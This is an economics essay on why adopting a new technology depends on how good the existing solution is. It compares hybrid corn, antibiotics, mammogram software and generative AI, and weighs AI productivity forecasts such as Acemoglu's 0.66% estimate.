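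If a firm already has an older system and is spending on its security, it gains from upgrading only if:

> √*θ*(new) + √*θ*(old) > 2√*λ*

With *λ* at 2 and an old system of capability 1, the new one has to be more than 3.3 times as capable before the firm will switch. The firm would turn down a system three times as capable as its own, even at no extra charge. The switching rule here includes a running cost that grows as the machine improves, so a better machine can be less worth buying.

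The effect disappears if the firm can give a more capable system no more access than the old one had. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more access than they needed. That suggests many firms limit access poorly. The model also assumes that access grows with capability, but no dataset records whether it does. Choi took the values of *λ* from the average cost of data breaches by industry and describes the results as illustrations. The model leaves out competition, which might force a firm to upgrade anyway.

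### Why deep learning seemed to have produced so little

In early 2022, a participant in an online discussion asked why deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had produced so little visible economic value. Six years had passed since AlphaGo, a deep-learning program, beat one of the world's best Go players. The questioner had expected products such as generated music, writing tools and much better web search.

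One answer was that deep learning was everywhere and people had stopped noticing it. It unlocked their phones, improved their photographs, filtered their spam, transcribed their calls and chose the next video. Anybody could have confirmed this by listing a phone's features, but the answer did not explain why so few products were obviously new.

Another answer was that turning research into a product takes years. A programmer at a large company described endless meetings before anything could go ahead, and also reported that large language models often beat well-tuned older methods by only 1–2% at ranking and recommendation. That gain can be worth a lot to a company with huge sales, but for a smaller one the old method would be good enough.

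By one participant's account, Google had neural translation far better than its existing system but could not release it until it had its own specialised chips, because a free service for the whole world has to cost almost nothing per sentence. Quality jumped when Google switched in 2016. A user comparing the two systems could not have seen that running cost caused the delay. Because the service was free before and after, hardly any of the improvement would have shown up in sales.

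OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of the products on the questioner's list now exist. Developers had been able to use GPT-3, an earlier model in the same family, since 2020, so part of the wait was for someone to build a simple product around a language model. But the models were also becoming more reliable, and several people in the discussion had named unreliability as the real obstacle. Simple products and more reliable models arrived in the same few years, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more. The translation case is clearer because Google already had the better system and was waiting for cheaper computing.

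### The circular use of "good enough"

Treating continued use as proof that an existing solution is good enough can explain any outcome. By that reasoning, reading mammograms unaided was not good enough when radiologists used computer-aided detection on three-quarters of them, but would have become good enough if use had fallen after Medicare dropped its extra $7 payment in 2018. The radiologists' eyesight had not changed, and this explanation leaves out the payment.

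Researchers can test whether a good incumbent is slowing automation by predicting who should switch first. Gross did this for slow tractor adoption by comparing wheat and corn counties. If AI is spreading slowly in radiology because radiologists already do the job well, it should spread first where they are scarce, such as in rural hospitals and on night shifts.

Zhang and colleagues' records allow a crude version of that test. Of the patients whose home area was known, 89% lived in metropolitan areas, compared with about 86% of all Americans, so there is no sign that places short of radiologists moved first. But three-quarters of the services analysed blood flow in the heart, which does not replace a radiologist's reading. A proper test would need records of AI reading ordinary scans in hospitals that cannot fill their radiologist posts.

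## Where adoption was fast, and how deep it went

Corn farming has detailed local records, which radiology lacks. Iowa's farmers adopted hybrid seed quickly, planting it on 6% of their corn land in 1935 and 90% in 1940. Any explanation of why people leave good machines unused also has to account for fast cases like this one. If the fast technologies also competed with good existing solutions, those solutions may not be why the slow ones stall.

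### Hybrid seed, state by state

American farmers traditionally saved seed from their best ears of corn and planted it the next spring. Hybrid seed comes from crossing lines that breeders have inbred for several generations, and it grows into a more vigorous plant. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each of 31 states:

> share = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

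Here *K* is the ceiling that the share approaches, *t* is the year, *b* sets the speed and *a* sets the starting date. Griliches counted adoption as starting when the curve passed 10% of the ceiling. His estimates imply these dates and speeds:

| State | Start | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling, as share of corn land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Indiana | 1937 | 4.8 | 100% |
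| Kansas | 1940 | 9.8 | 94% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Texas | 1944 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 8.6 | 80% |

For most of the years before 1948, Alabama's farmers had no good hybrid corn to adopt. Hybrids bred for Iowa did badly in the South, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and good southern hybrids appeared only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the places where corn covered the most land and each sales visit sold the most seed.

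Once hybrid corn seed was on sale, farmers adopted it faster where they stood to gain more. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) estimated that hybrids raised yields by 15–20% nearly everywhere, a gain worth more on good land and large farms. At 15%, a farmer with 60 acres yielding 50 bushels each would gain 450 bushels a year, while a farmer with 15 acres yielding 20 bushels each would gain 45. Griliches found that yields and corn acreage per farm explained much of the difference in adoption speed between areas. In the dry western parts of Kansas and Nebraska, where hybrids were profitable only on the better land, their share of corn acreage levelled off at 30–60%.

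A farmer could try hybrid seed at little cost by planting a few acres of it beside the old kind, with the same equipment, and comparing the two at harvest. Almost no farmers planted their whole crop with hybrids the first time.

The main objection comes from the economic historian Richard Sutch, who points out in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (2008) that Griliches's evidence for the 15–20% gain dates from 1940 or later. Hybrids outyielded the old varieties in nearly all of 166 comparisons from Iowa's field trials between 1926 and 1940. But farmers had to buy hybrid seed every year, and Sutch argues that before 1937 the extra corn was not clearly worth the expense. He credits the early sales to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the largest hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. One experimental hybrid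 then proved able to survive dry weather in the droughts of 1934 and 1936.

Sutch's argument applies best to the first few percent of Iowa's corn land. Most of the rise to 90% came after the 1936 drought, when many farmers had just seen their old corn fail. The old corn was still a weak solution, but the drought exposed its weakness, and a government campaign had already urged farmers to buy hybrid seed.

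Farmers adopted the seed long before they got its full benefit. American corn yields averaged about 25 bushels an acre before 1936 and 135 in 2000–02. Much of that rise depended on synthetic fertiliser, denser planting and tractors, which replaced horses that needed wide paths between the rows. Farmers could buy the seed first and reorganise their farms afterwards, whereas a factory owner who bought individual motors in 1900 gained little until the factory's layout changed.

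### Penicillin and its successors

Penicillin had even weaker competition. Doctors had sulfa drugs for some infections and little more than nursing for others. American factories made 21 billion units of penicillin in 1943, mostly for the armed forces, and more than 6.8 trillion in 1945, when pharmacies began to sell it to the public. A dose that cost $20 in 1943 cost about 55 cents in 1946. Doctors could prescribe it in the usual way and often saw results within days.

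Tetracycline spread quickly even though doctors already had similar antibiotics that worked well when it came out in 1953. The sociologist James Coleman and his colleagues used pharmacy records to follow its use among doctors in four Illinois towns, and found that most had prescribed it within about a year and a half. The improvement was modest, mainly fewer side effects, but it was enough because doctors only had to write a different name on the prescription.

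### Chatbots, computers and the internet

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, spread faster than earlier computing technologies. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025) cites a survey in which 40% of American employees used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023. The internet took about five years to become as widely adopted as AI did in two. The first mass-market personal computer reached early buyers in 1981, but most American homes did not have a computer until 20 years later.

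The comparison favors AI in one respect. A computer in 1981 cost a household a large part of a month's income or more, while most people who tried ChatGPT already owned a device that could run it, and the basic version was free. AI could spread quickly because it relied on computers and internet access, which had already spread more slowly. It has spread less where fewer people have them. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

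Companies' use of AI has grown more slowly than their employees' use. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17–20% of U.S. firms used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October the share was 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied.

Britain has two official measures of how many businesses use AI. In a government survey, the share rose from 16% to 32% in a year, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. The latest round consisted of 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). The ONS, Britain's statistics agency, counts only firms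 with ten or more staff, and found that the share using AI rose from 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026.

British firms adopted AI faster than they had planned. In the 2025 survey round, 16% used AI, 5% planned to and 80% did neither, according to Technopolis, the consultancy that helped to run it. If the two samples are comparable, at least a tenth of all British firms adopted AI within a year of having no plans to. American firms predicted their adoption more accurately. More than 20% told the Census Bureau in late 2025 that they would be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed.

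### How many people use it, and for how long

Surveys of the same country at the same time give adoption rates from 12% to 78%, depending on what they count.

| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| American workers whose employer uses AI, November 2025 | 78% |
| American workers who use generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% |
| American workers who used it for work every day of the previous week, November 2025 | 12% |
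| American firms that use AI, December 2025 | 18% |
| American firms with 250 or more staff that use AI, October 2026 | 41% |

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports the 2025 figures and explains why they differ. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with at least 250 employ 56% of workers. Counting firms therefore mostly measures adoption at small businesses, while counting workers mostly reflects large ones. The 78% is best read as an upper limit on the share of people who have access to AI through their jobs.

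Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. When it asked about use "in any of its business functions", the figure rose to about 18%. In September 2025 a widely shared chart seemed to show adoption falling at large companies. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, repeated the analysis a year later and found that, under the new wording, adoption in the same group had risen from about 30% in February to 41% in October. Since 19 October the survey has used the term "Super Intelligence" because of a presidential order directing agencies to do so, so the next figures may not be comparable either.

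Most of this use is light. In a survey of American executives that Allen cites, 35% used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours. In Britain, the ONS found that only 10% of the firms using AI described their use as extensive, or 3.5% of all firms with ten or more staff. Only 15% of the firms using AI said more than half their employees used it in their daily work. The number of AI technologies per firm, a rough measure of depth, has risen only from 1.4 to 1.6 since 2023.

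Employees often adopt AI before their employers do. The ONS found that 55% of British employees used AI for work or education, against 35% of firms. The two questions differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an employee can open a free chatbot without asking anybody, while a company has to choose a supplier, protect its data and decide who checks the output. Difficulty finding a use for AI was among the most common reasons firms gave the ONS for delay, along with cost and lack of expertise. Firms that struggle to find a use may have existing methods that are good enough, or they may not yet know what AI can do.

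### Coding assistants and personal agents

Programmers have adopted AI more deeply than most people. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, about half of the professionals used AI tools every day, although people who answer such surveys probably like new tools. Appel and colleagues found that coding made up 36% of conversations with Claude in August 2025. Between the previous winter and August, the share of all conversations that created new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share that fixed errors fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. When businesses connected Claude to their own software, 77% of use involved handing over a task instead of working through it with Claude, compared with about half in the ordinary chatbot. Anthropic's customers include many programmers, so these figures overstate coding's share of all AI use.

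Experiments on coding assistants have reached very different results.

| Experiment | Participants and work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub and Microsoft, 2023 | 95 freelance programmers each wrote the same small web server | 56% less time |
| Three companies, including Microsoft and Accenture, results from 2024 | 4,867 developers at their ordinary jobs | 26% more finished tasks |
| METR, 2025 | 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well | 19% more time |

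METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that developers in its study believed AI had made them about 20% faster. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, so AI was being compared with people who already knew the code well, whereas everybody in the GitHub experiment started from an empty file. The tools have improved a great deal since early 2025. When METR repeated its study with newer ones, the returning developers seemed to be faster with AI, but many avoided tasks that they might have to do without it, which made the result hard to trust.

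Automation is unusually easy to adopt in software development. A programmer can try a coding assistant in an afternoon, run the code to see whether it works, and undo a change that doesn't. Running the code misses some errors, especially security flaws, but it catches many before customers see them.

Personal agents, which several companies launched in autumn 2026, have no such check. They act through a user's own accounts, to send email or buy things, for example. They are too new for good studies of how much people rely on them, but the break-even rule from the smart bulb applies. If an agent saves five minutes on a purchase, and a wrong purchase takes 45 minutes to notice and return, the agent saves time only if it gets fewer than one purchase in ten wrong. For somebody who can reorder in one minute from a shop's app, the limit is about one in 46. An agent that asks before it pays will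 make fewer wrong purchases, but the user then has to read the request.

### Output, pay and jobs

*AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, found that AI raised productivity by 20–60% in controlled experiments and 15–30% in field experiments, where people do their own jobs. Over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Some of the gains for inexperienced workers may come from pasting in the AI's answer unchanged.

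Such gains have little effect on a whole job when people use AI for only a small part of it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI raises their output by 25% during that time, it saves them about 22 minutes, or about 1% of a 40-hour week. A programmer who used it for 20 hours a week at the same gain would save five hours.

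Although 69% of the firms surveyed used AI, nine in ten executives said it had had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

The strongest evidence on pay comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of what people earn. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI should affect heavily, such as marketing, IT support and teaching, and tracked their monthly earnings and hours until December 2024. They compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's release for workers who took up chatbots and those who did not. Two years after the release, they could rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either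 direction.

Light use cannot fully explain the result, which also held for intensive users, for workplaces that had invested heavily and for workers who reported large gains, according to the University of Chicago's edition of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. An earlier version put the average time saved at about 3%. An employee on a fixed salary who finishes early may do something else, and neither pay nor recorded hours will change. The Danish records measure pay and hours, so they could miss a rise in output.

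Employers created new tasks, such as checking what the AI produces, and chatbot users moved more often than non-users to better-paid occupations where the tools were more useful. There were too few of these moves to raise average earnings.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues contrast Denmark with a 13% fall in junior employment in the United States. The best-known source for that figure is a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, based on records from ADP, a large payroll company. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work in the same firms. The study classifies jobs by what AI could affect, so it does not show that the employers who cut junior jobs were using AI. The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and heavy hiring by technology companies just before it could also explain some of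 the fall. The Danish study measured actual chatbot use and found no effect on early-career jobs, but its data end in 2024, before coding agents were common.

Most companies surveyed say AI has not changed their staffing. In a US Census Bureau survey between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% said AI had not affected their total employment, 2.3% said it had raised it and 2.0% said it had lowered it (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Among British firms that use AI to improve their operations, the ONS found that 6% had cut staff, 1% had added some and 63% had seen no change. These are percentages of firms, so a few large employers could still have cut many jobs.

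### What people did before they had a chatbot

Generative AI's most common uses already had existing solutions. If good incumbents slow adoption, we would expect it to spread first where the old method was poor or missing. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study of usage records by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, found that about a quarter of messages were requests for information, which people could already find with a search engine, and about another quarter concerned writing. In roughly two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they supplied, so it was often standing in for a colleague or friend who might have read a draft.

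Programmers could get free help by posting questions on the Stack Overflow website, but they had to wait for a stranger to answer. In a separate study, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Some of the displaced work was paid. In their review, they report that demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50% in online freelance markets.

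Other users had no real alternative. A student stuck on a problem at midnight rarely has a tutor, and a two-person business rarely has a marketing department. The ONS found that 17% of firms using AI with fewer than ten staff used it extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. This is what one would expect if small firms have fewer specialists who could do the work instead. But some of the gap may have other causes, since large firms were more likely to be unsure how much they used AI, and a three-person firm needs only three heavy users for its use to be extensive.

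Most chatbot use so far has probably replaced older methods that were slow, cost money or required a favour. The chatbot did not have to beat them at everything, because people could keep their search engine and their colleagues and use the chatbot only when it was more convenient.

### Scoring fast and slow cases

In the table below, a score of 2 means that a feature should speed adoption, 0 means that it should slow it, and 1 is in between. The columns cover how weak the existing solution is, how little a trial costs, how little people must reorganise, whether the person who decides also benefits, and how little harm an error does.

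| Case | Weak incumbent | Cheap trial | Little to reorganise | Decider gains | Cheap errors | Total | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | Ordinary treatment within a few years |
| Trying a chatbot at work | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 41% of American workers in three years |
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 6% to 90% of corn land in five years |
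| Coding assistants | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | About half of surveyed professionals use them daily |
| Tetracycline | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Most doctors within a year and a half |
| Dictating messages on a phone | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Most people still type |
| Smart lighting | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | At most 24% of American households |
| Computer-aided mammogram reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 74% of American mammograms in 12 years |
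| Relying on a chatbot for most of a job | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Uncommon so far |
| Electric motors in factories | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | About 35 years to supply half the power |
| Dial telephones in small towns | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Up to 59 years after AT&T's first |

The scores are rough judgements, and many could move by a point. Cases with higher totals mostly spread faster. A single 0 seems to matter more than the total, since all the cases without a 0 spread quickly and most of those with one stalled or took decades.

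Tetracycline and phone dictation break the pattern because they have identical scores but opposite outcomes. Tetracycline was at least as good as the older antibiotics in nearly every way that mattered to a doctor. Dictation is faster than typing but worse in some of the places where people write messages. So a good incumbent is hardest to replace when it keeps some advantages. If the new product is a little better at everything and switching takes no money or effort, it replaces even a very good incumbent.

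Mammogram software received two scores of 0 but still spread widely, helped by Medicare payments. The speed of adoption is therefore weak evidence of whether a technology is useful.

Some of the difference comes from the adopters, who aren't covered in the table. *Technology Adoption* compares when American states adopted hybrid corn, tractors, home computers in the 1990s and effective treatments for heart attacks such as beta blockers. The same states tended to adopt all of them early. Early adoption was correlated with high-school graduation rates in 1928 and with social capital (the strength of local ties and trust), but not with income per head. Griliches had argued that such differences between people mostly cancel out over large areas, and that profit explains the differences that remain. The two findings are partly compatible, because in his data areas with good farmland often had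 good schooling too.

The larger weakness is that anyone scoring these cases already knows how they turned out. A fair test needs scores written down in advance. On the same features, a personal agent would score 1 for the incumbent, 2 for the trial, 1 for reorganisation, 2 for the decider and 0 for errors when it spends the user's money. These scores imply that many people will try one, use will grow fastest for tasks that are easy to undo, such as sorting email, and most users will still approve each payment themselves in several years.

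## Whether good incumbents mislead forecasts of economic impact

Many people may try a personal agent without it having much effect on output or jobs. The argument that good existing solutions mislead forecasters is about those larger effects:

1. People adopt a new system only if its advantage over what they already use covers the cost of switching.
2. Capability tests measure a system against a fixed standard, not against what people already use.
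3. For many tasks, what people already use is good enough.
4. Forecasts that go straight from capability to economic impact therefore overstate the impact in the near term.

For the conclusion to follow from these premises, the forecaster must also have judged capability correctly, made no allowance for slow adoption, and included every effect that arises without wide adoption.

### How well the premises hold

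People sometimes adopt a system that has no advantage over what they already use. Medicare's payments, for example, led American radiologists to use computer-aided detection although they found no more cancer with it. Such adoption brings little benefit, so it also leads forecasters to overestimate economic impact.

It is largely true that test scores can mislead forecasts when the existing tool is good. In July 2026 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, used speech recognition as a warning about AI in an essay that appears in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program from 1997, was already 95% accurate, but consumers gained almost nothing over the next twenty years. Acemoglu blames company takeovers, products aimed at the wrong market and incompatible software. A simpler explanation for the early years is that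 dictation was slower than typing. In a 1999 experiment, people entered text less than half as fast by voice as with a keyboard, so a program could be 95% accurate and still be worse than a keyboard.

Some newer tests do compare AI with existing methods. In OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, professionals in 44 occupations judge a model's work against a human expert's. This solves part of the problem, but it still leaves out the cost of switching and what the employee knows about the firm.

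Whether an existing solution is good enough depends on the price of the alternative. In Svanberg and colleagues' estimates for computer vision, people were good enough at most exposed tasks if each firm had to build its own system, but at few if the whole economy shared one. Existing solutions are most likely to be good enough for household chores that nobody is paid to do, such as switching on a lamp. They are least likely to be good enough for skilled office work, which is expensive and which firms can increasingly hand to a rented AI model.

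### Hanson's linear regression

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, applied similar reasoning to AI in 2016. His Overcoming Bias post *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* repeated a computer scientist's remark that most firms that thought they wanted advanced machine learning "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". Linear regression, a nineteenth-century method, fits a straight-line relationship between numbers, such as a shop's prices and its sales.

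Hanson compared machine learning to an improvement that works only on the largest pipes. It would make for impressive demonstrations, but most of the value of pipes lies in many small uses. Deep learning needed a lot of data and skilled staff, so it suited a few big problems. Managers who followed the fashion were applying it to small problems, where it often produced less value than older methods. He concluded that the boom would soon bust and that the technology could not remake the world economy in two decades.

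Hanson's remark about regression has held up fairly well for the job he had in mind, predicting things from a firm's own tables of data. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found that older methods based on decision trees still beat deep learning on medium-sized tables, though a newer model, TabPFN, has since done better on small ones. Hanson also said that cleaning the data matters more than the choice of method, and Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory makes a similar point about AI. In 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, a Chinese account of a discussion at Harvard in September 2026, McCrory argues that large firms will get little from AI until they reorganise their data and give the models the right context.

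The AI boom that Hanson expected to bust had not done so ten years later, when Acemoglu, who is no enthusiast, described record investment in chips, data centres and AI companies. Hanson assumed that AI would remain a prediction tool that each firm had to fit to its own data. A developer now trains a language model once, mostly on public text, and a two-person business can rent it for pennies, so the technology has become practical for small-scale uses too.

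Hanson also underestimated what deep learning would be able to do, as did some of his readers. One commenter on the post said it was a long way from doing help desk work or music acceptably, and companies now sell it for both. Regression is still good enough for forecasting next month's sales, but firms mostly use AI for writing and coding, which regression never did. Hanson's claim about the world economy covers the period to 2036 and is so far consistent with the productivity statistics.

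### What followed the exposure forecasts

Hanson was arguing against Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of American employment was at risk of computerisation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". American employers added more than 20 million jobs between 2013 and 2025, and unemployment was 4.1% when McCrory spoke in 2026.

Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could technically do. They did not estimate how many employers would automate or predict mass unemployment, so the growth in jobs is stronger evidence against the way many people read their figure than against the figure itself. The figure also depended on their method. A 2016 OECD working paper by the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used the tasks that individual workers reported doing, instead of scoring whole occupations, and put the share of American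 jobs at high risk at 9%.

Frey and Osborne's scores for single occupations were wrong in both directions. They gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of computerisation, but the number of accountants has grown. They gave telemarketers 99%, and more than half of those jobs have gone, though cheap automated calls and tighter rules contributed. Writers and authors got about 4%, yet writing was one of the skills for which online freelance demand fell after ChatGPT appeared. Frey and Osborne gave too little weight to the rest of an accountant's job and to how well people did it. They were wrong about writers because they thought it would take longer for computers to become capable of creative work.

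### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Acemoglu explicitly accounts for existing solutions in his forecast, so we can see how much difference they make. He starts from Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when a task gets cheaper, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) rises by the task's share of the economy multiplied by the proportional saving. For example, if work that makes up 2% of GDP becomes 10% cheaper, the economy produces about 0.2% more from the same labour and capital.

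The calculation is usually described as three numbers multiplied together, but the published version needs a fourth, because AI saves labour and leaves the other costs of a task alone:

> productivity gain = exposed share × share worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists Acemoglu's values.

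| Input | Value | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect, as a share of GDP | 20% | Exposure scores for language models by Eloundou and colleagues |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision |
| Average saving in labour cost | 27% | The average of two early experiments, on writing (40%) and customer support (14%) |
| Labour's share of costs in those tasks | 53.5% | Industry accounts, adjusted for exposure |

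The product is 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives this as an upper limit and lowers it to 0.53% because some future uses will involve tasks that are harder for AI to learn. The often-quoted 0.71% comes from the April 2024 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Using a labour share of 57% instead of 53.5% reproduces the 0.71% figure.

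Acemoglu's forecast doesn't rest on AI's capability alone, so if it is too optimistic, the reason is not that it neglects existing solutions. The 27% figure comes from comparing workers who have AI with workers who don't, and the 23% figure comes from comparing the cost of a system with the cost of the people it would replace.

However, the 23% is poorly suited to this calculation. It was estimated for computer vision, while the 20% was estimated for language models. It is also based on each firm paying for its own system, whereas most firms now rent one. Finally, Acemoglu applies it to a whole decade, during which the price of AI will probably fall a lot.

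Other economists use the same formula with different values. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) got 6.8% over ten years, ten times Acemoglu's figure. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes three scenarios to 2030, with gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over six years. The table below keeps each group's other inputs and changes only the share of exposed tasks worth automating.

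| Share worth automating | Where the share comes from | With Acemoglu's other inputs | With Aghion and Bunel's | With Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | Li and colleagues, one vision system per firm | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 23% | Svanberg and colleagues, one system per firm | 0.7% | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| 49% | The same study, with free data and a small team | 1.4% | 6.7% | 11.8% |
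| 88% | The same study, one system for the whole economy | 2.5% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| 100% | No existing solution is good enough | 2.9% | 13.7% | 24.0% |

Removing every good existing solution would raise Acemoglu's estimate about fourfold, to 2.9%. That is still under 0.3% a year, so his forecast is low mainly for other reasons. Compared with Aghion and Bunel, he assumes that a third as many tasks are exposed, that slightly less than half the share of them is worth automating, and that automation saves two-thirds as much. On a log scale, the number of exposed tasks accounts for nearly half of the gap between the two forecasts, and the share worth automating accounts for about a third.

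The figures towards the bottom right are rough because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. All the shares come from studies of computer vision, and Li and colleagues define the share differently from Svanberg and colleagues.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, used Acemoglu's framework with a different measure of exposure. Its *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* counts a job as exposed if generative AI could do at least half of its activities, and projects a productivity gain of 1.5% by 2035.

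The inputs also tend to move together. A better model can affect more tasks, save more on each and be worth installing in more firms. Doubling the first three of Acemoglu's numbers multiplies the answer by eight, to 5.3%. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that the paper sets aside the most important ways AI could affect the economy before estimating anything. The formula covers savings on existing tasks, so it barely counts goods and kinds of work that do not exist yet.

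Acemoglu has kept roughly the same view. In the July 2026 essay he expects AI to be able to completely take over less than 5% of work in the next ten years, close to the 4.6% from multiplying 20% by 23%. In August he told Fortune (2026) that there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, that employment in customer service had barely moved, and that AI needs "a lot of detailed babysitting". He told MIT Technology Review, in a remark reproduced by MIT Stone Center, that marketing AI agents as replacements for people is "just a losing proposition".

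Yet *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026), a summary of a 60 Minutes newsletter, lists him among economists who warn that unemployment could triple within a decade on the current course. Tripling from 4.1% would put another 8% of the labour force out of work, which is hard to reconcile with AI replacing under 5% of work. He may expect the 5% figure but fear a tripling if companies keep trying to replace people. The summary is second-hand, so it is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

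McCrory uses the time people save on tasks they bring to Claude to estimate that current models and patterns of use could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, if the savings spread through the economy over ten years. That would compound to nearly 20%. Labour productivity is a broader measure than Acemoglu's, but that difference cannot explain such a wide gap between their estimates. People bring Claude the tasks it is good at, and McCrory's estimate depends on how far he assumes the savings spread, which is the point in dispute.

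### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's full effects will take decades, for reasons that Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains in detail. They argue that developers learn how to make an AI product reliable partly by watching it in use, and that much of what employees know about how a firm works is unwritten, so no model can train on it. Each round of improvement therefore has to wait for some deployment, which is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the medical-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

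They also point to how little people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, which implies a labour productivity gain of 0.125–0.875%. Programmers now use it far more, but most other people still use it lightly.

This account treats safety, organisation and law as bigger obstacles than good existing solutions. But good existing solutions make those obstacles easier to tolerate. A hospital can wait for better evidence on a sepsis tool because it already has nurses who check on patients. If it had no other way to detect sepsis, patients would die while it waited, and its managers would be under pressure to accept a worse tool.

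Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the limits of their claim. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had written a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The five agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody builds a system that can do nearly everything people can, and that such a system, if it came soon, would not be normal. Much of their remaining disagreement is about when that will happen. The Carnegie Endowment puts Narayanan, Kapoor and Acemoglu in a group it calls "the patient", and treats capabilities and diffusion as one question. This makes it harder to see whether somebody is patient because they think AI is weak or because they think firms are slow to adopt it.

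### Four replies

**New firms have no old system to replace.** They are like the new cotton mills that started with electricity while older mills kept their steam engines. *Automation As Colonization Wave* argues that existing companies are built so thoroughly around people that someone has to rethink them before they can exploit AI.

New US firms, though, employ only about 2% of private-sector workers in their first year, so ten years' worth would employ about a fifth of workers even if all of them relied on AI and none failed. But employment is the wrong measure of impact when a firm can serve many customers with few staff. ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by a quarter within six months, without OpenAI hiring the people who used to answer questions there.

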